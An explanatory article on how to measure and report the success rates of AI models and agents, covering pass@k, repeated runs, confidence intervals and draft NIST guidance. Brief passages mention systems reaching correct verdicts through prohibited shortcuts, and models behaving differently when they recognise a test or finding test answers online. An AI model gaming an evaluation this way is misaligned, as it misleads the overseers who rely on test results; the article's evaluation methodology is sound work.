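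Every attempt counts toward the success rate, including those that crash, run out of time or end in a refusal, because none of these gives the user a usable result. A rate that leaves them out measures only how often the model is right when it finishes. If the tester's own equipment fails, the tester can fairly rerun the attempt, provided they set that rule beforehand and report how often they used it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest network, but a technical fault cut another run short. Counting that run as a failure would make the rate 11 in 12.

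The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a success. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on auditing hospital records in 750 cases, for example to establish whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems reached the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Counting only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the ranking. A correct verdict reached by a shortcut is weaker evidence that the system will get the next case right, because the same shortcut may produce a wrong verdict there.

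Finally, the tester publishes the number of successes and attempts for each task. Readers can then work out pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts, and reweight the tasks to match their own mix of requests. They can also see where a model got worse even though its average improved. The extra training that improved Qwen3.8-27B on office tasks raised its pass@1 on the banking tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%, but Milletarì and Kundu found that its success rate had fallen on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops are surely due to chance, but a bank that mostly gets requests like those 28 might be worse off with the newer version.

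Testers can publish these counts without the tasks themselves, which might end up in the training data of later models if published. A short label for each task, such as "hotel bill in a foreign currency", is usually enough.

### Choosing the measure

Which number to report depends on what happens after an attempt:

| What happens after an attempt | What to report |
|---|---|
| The user acts on the first result | pass@1 |
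| A program checks the result and tries again if it fails | pass@k, for the number of attempts the system allows and the checker it will really use, plus the share of tasks on which that checker accepts a wrong result |
| The system handles the same kind of request again and again, unsupervised | pass^k, alongside pass@1 |
| A person checks every result | Cost per usable result, including failed attempts and the person's time |

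The choice can change a score a great deal. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each of 198 doctoral-level science questions 100 times at temperature 0. The questions came from GPQA and had four possible answers each. The researchers, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, counted a question as passed only if GPT-4o answered it correctly often enough, and tried three thresholds:

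| Correct answers required out of 100 | Questions passed | Where the researchers think it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | about 47% | Asking several times and taking the majority answer |
| 90 | about 36% | Work where human-level error is acceptable |
| 100 | about 30% | Work that tolerates no errors |

At the strictest threshold, the researchers could not distinguish GPT-4o's score from the 25% they expected from guessing. This comparison is unfair to the model, because a guesser would score 25% only by picking one answer per question and repeating it all 100 times. Someone who guessed afresh each time would pass almost no questions at any of the three thresholds.

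Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Neither wording did clearly better overall, but the polite one raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but a tester who looks only at averages can't tell whether they are.

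Another error is to put the wrong counts into the pass@k formula, which needs the number of independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the number of unit tests instead. Suppose an agent writes one program, and it passes four of ten tests. Entering ten attempts and four successes gives a pass@5 of 97.6%, although the agent made only one attempt and failed. If the program had passed two of five tests, the result would be 100%. The tests all run on the same program, so they don't show what a second attempt would produce.

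In a simulation, this mistake raised the average pass@5 of three agents from 4.2% to 96.6%. Jiang and colleagues call it current practice, but their evidence comes from their own benchmark, so it is unclear how common the mistake is. Reporting the share of tests passed can also mislead. In their pilot on five real software problems, an agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but only one of the five programs solved its problem.

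### How many tasks and how many attempts

Suppose a tester attempts each of T tasks K times and averages the results to estimate the success rate on all requests of the same kind. If the tasks are a random sample of those requests, the variance of that average, as Milletarì and Kundu derive it, is:

(across-task variance + within-task variance / K) / T

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured average. It is roughly the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured average.

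Take a model that always succeeds at a quarter of tasks, always fails at another quarter and has a 50% chance on the rest. Both variances are then 0.125, and the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error for all similar requests | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
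| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Making ten attempts at each of the 200 tasks instead of one lowers the standard error only from 3.5 points to 2.6, and further attempts could not bring it below 2.5. A single attempt at each of 400 tasks gives a slightly lower standard error than ten at each of 200, with a fifth of the attempts. This is because adding tasks reduces the error from variation both within and between tasks, while adding attempts per task reduces only the error from variation within tasks.

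The last column is for readers who care only about the tasks in the benchmark, so it includes no uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the success rate on those tasks benchmark accuracy and the success rate on all similar questions generalized accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Users nearly always care about generalized accuracy, because their requests are not in the benchmark.

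Treating every attempt as a separate task can make a score look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48.3%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to calculate each task's success rate, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide it by the square root of the number of tasks.

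More attempts per task make sense when tasks are expensive to prepare, for instance because an expert has to work out the right answer. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when K is about:

√(within-task variance / across-task variance × cost of preparing a task / cost of an attempt)

If the two variances are equal, and a task costs $50 to prepare and $2 to attempt, the best K is five.

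Repeated attempts are also the only way to learn whether a model is consistent on a task. If its success rate is 50%, two attempts will have the same result half the time, but five will all have the same result only 6% of the time. Five attempts are therefore enough to reveal the inconsistency on most such tasks. They won't reliably reveal a failure rate of one in 20, because the model would still succeed on all five attempts 77% of the time.

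### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score changes when only chance differs between runs. They tested three models with two agent set-ups and two temperature settings, which makes 12 combinations. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

For a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent based on Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and it lowered another agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore measure a much worse agent than the one people use.

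The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer who runs an agent once, makes a change that has no effect and runs it again will see an improvement of at least two points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a true two-point improvement 80% of the time, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. A ten-point improvement usually shows up in a single run.

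These figures all come from the same 500 problems. A developer who wants to know whether a change helps on other software also has to account for how much the results depend on which problems were chosen, and more runs on the same problems can't measure that.

### A confidence interval for one success in fifty

The success rate on a single task needs a different calculation, especially when successes are rare. For one success in 50 attempts, that calculation gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 10.6%. If the true success rate were 0.05%, 50 attempts would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 10.6%, they would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time.

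At the upper end of this range, a user would need about nine attempts on average to get a success, and at the lower end about 2,000. Ten successes in 500 attempts would also be a 2% success rate, but the interval would narrow to between about 1% and 3.6%.

The common shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors does not work here. For one success in fifty tries, it gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible rates and leaves out plausible ones. After no successes, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model can never succeed.

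### A complete report for an invented assistant

Suppose a company tests an assistant that reads expense claims and enters them in the accounts. It draws 200 claims at random from the previous quarter and has the assistant attempt each one ten times:

| Successes in ten attempts | Number of claims | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 9 | 20 | 180 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
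| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 1,440 |

Of the 560 failed attempts, 60 crashed, 40 ended in a refusal and 460 produced a wrong entry without any warning.

The assistant's pass@1 is 1,440 out of 2,000, or 72%. The standard deviation of the 200 success rates is 0.39, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 77%. Treating the 2,000 attempts as separate claims would have given an interval of 70% to 74%.

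A salesperson could choose a more flattering figure from the same counts:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| pass@10 | 85% |
| pass@3 | 80% |
| Success rate without crashes and refusals | 75.8% |
| pass@1 | 72% |
| pass^3 | 63.7% |
| pass^10 | 55% |

The company has no program that recognises a correct entry, so its staff can't get the 80% by having the assistant try three times. If each attempt costs $0.20 and a person checks every entry, at $1 for two minutes' work, a correct entry costs $1.20 / 0.72, or $1.67. That leaves out the cost of redoing the failures.

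The results for individual claims are more useful than any of these scores. The assistant failed every attempt on 26 of the sample's 28 foreign-currency claims and succeeded on two of ten attempts at each of the other two. On the remaining 172 claims, its success rate was 83%. The difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the pattern is real, but the company noticed it only after seeing the results and should ideally confirm it on new claims.

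Staff who use the assistant should read something like this:

"On a single attempt, the assistant enters about 72% of our expense claims correctly (95% confidence interval: 67% to 77%) and about 23% wrongly without warning. Users should therefore check every entry and do foreign-currency claims themselves."

Beneath the success rate, the company should state that it tested 200 randomly chosen claims ten times each and counted crashes and refusals as failures. It should also give the model version, the prompt, the test date and the number of successes for each claim.

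### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance covers much of this, but none of it is binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft set of practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

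Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much the results for each task vary between runs. The draft only suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks.

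The variance formula partly supports both NIST and the commenters. If an evaluator only wants the average, extra attempts at the same tasks soon stop helping, so NIST is right to treat them as optional. But a single run cannot measure consistency, and the commenters are right that consistency matters for any system that will act alone.

In guidance published in July, the International Network goes further than the draft on this point. It tells evaluators to run several attempts per task and to document the number of attempts and how they combined the results, for instance as an average or as pass@k. Evaluators should also keep full logs, but the Network doesn't require them to publish the counts for each task. It leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

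Benchmarks vary just as much in what they report. APEX-Accounting reports pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8, while FrontierMath Erdős scores a single attempt at each problem. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents report pass@1 from one run per task. Papers that average several runs rarely give the number of runs.

### Cost, unrealistic tests and models that change

The most common objection to repeated attempts is their cost. The hypothetical assistant's 2,000 attempts would cost $400, a small expense for most companies. Ten attempts at each of the 68 Erdős conjectures, at $300 per attempt, would cost $204,000. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this expense is a problem for universities, but argue that decisions based on noisy scores cost more in the long run.

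A tester can save money by attempting every task once and repeating only a random subset. Statistical models can also reduce the number of attempts needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses one to estimate how success rates are spread across a benchmark's tasks, and its estimates from five attempts per task closely follow those from 80. This works because the tasks together provide a lot of information about the spread. The model doesn't make the result for any one task much more certain, since five successes in five attempts are still compatible with a success rate of 55%.

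A harder problem is that test tasks may differ from real requests. The confidence interval of 67% to 77% accounts for chance in the company's selection of claims, but not for changes such as a new expenses policy or a new office abroad. According to the International Network's guidance, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it has internet access, it may find the test answers online.

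The best remedy is to keep measuring after the assistant is in use. If someone checks 50 randomly chosen entries a month, the standard error is about six percentage points after one month and under two after a year. Each entry is a new task attempted once, which is the most efficient way to estimate the average, and the entries come from the work the company cares about.

Regular checks would also help with the last objection, that a model can change after the test. Its developer may replace it with a new version, and the company that runs it may introduce a bug or compress the model to save money. The International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A reported success rate should therefore include the test date, model version and provider.

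If repeating the whole test after every update is too expensive, the company could retry just the 110 claims that the assistant got right in all ten attempts. Trying each one once would cost $22. If the success rate on those claims had fallen to 97%, there would be a 96% chance of at least one failure. One failure wouldn't prove that anything had changed, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%. Several failures would justify repeating the full test. For another $6, the company could retry the 30 claims that always failed, to see whether the new version can handle them.
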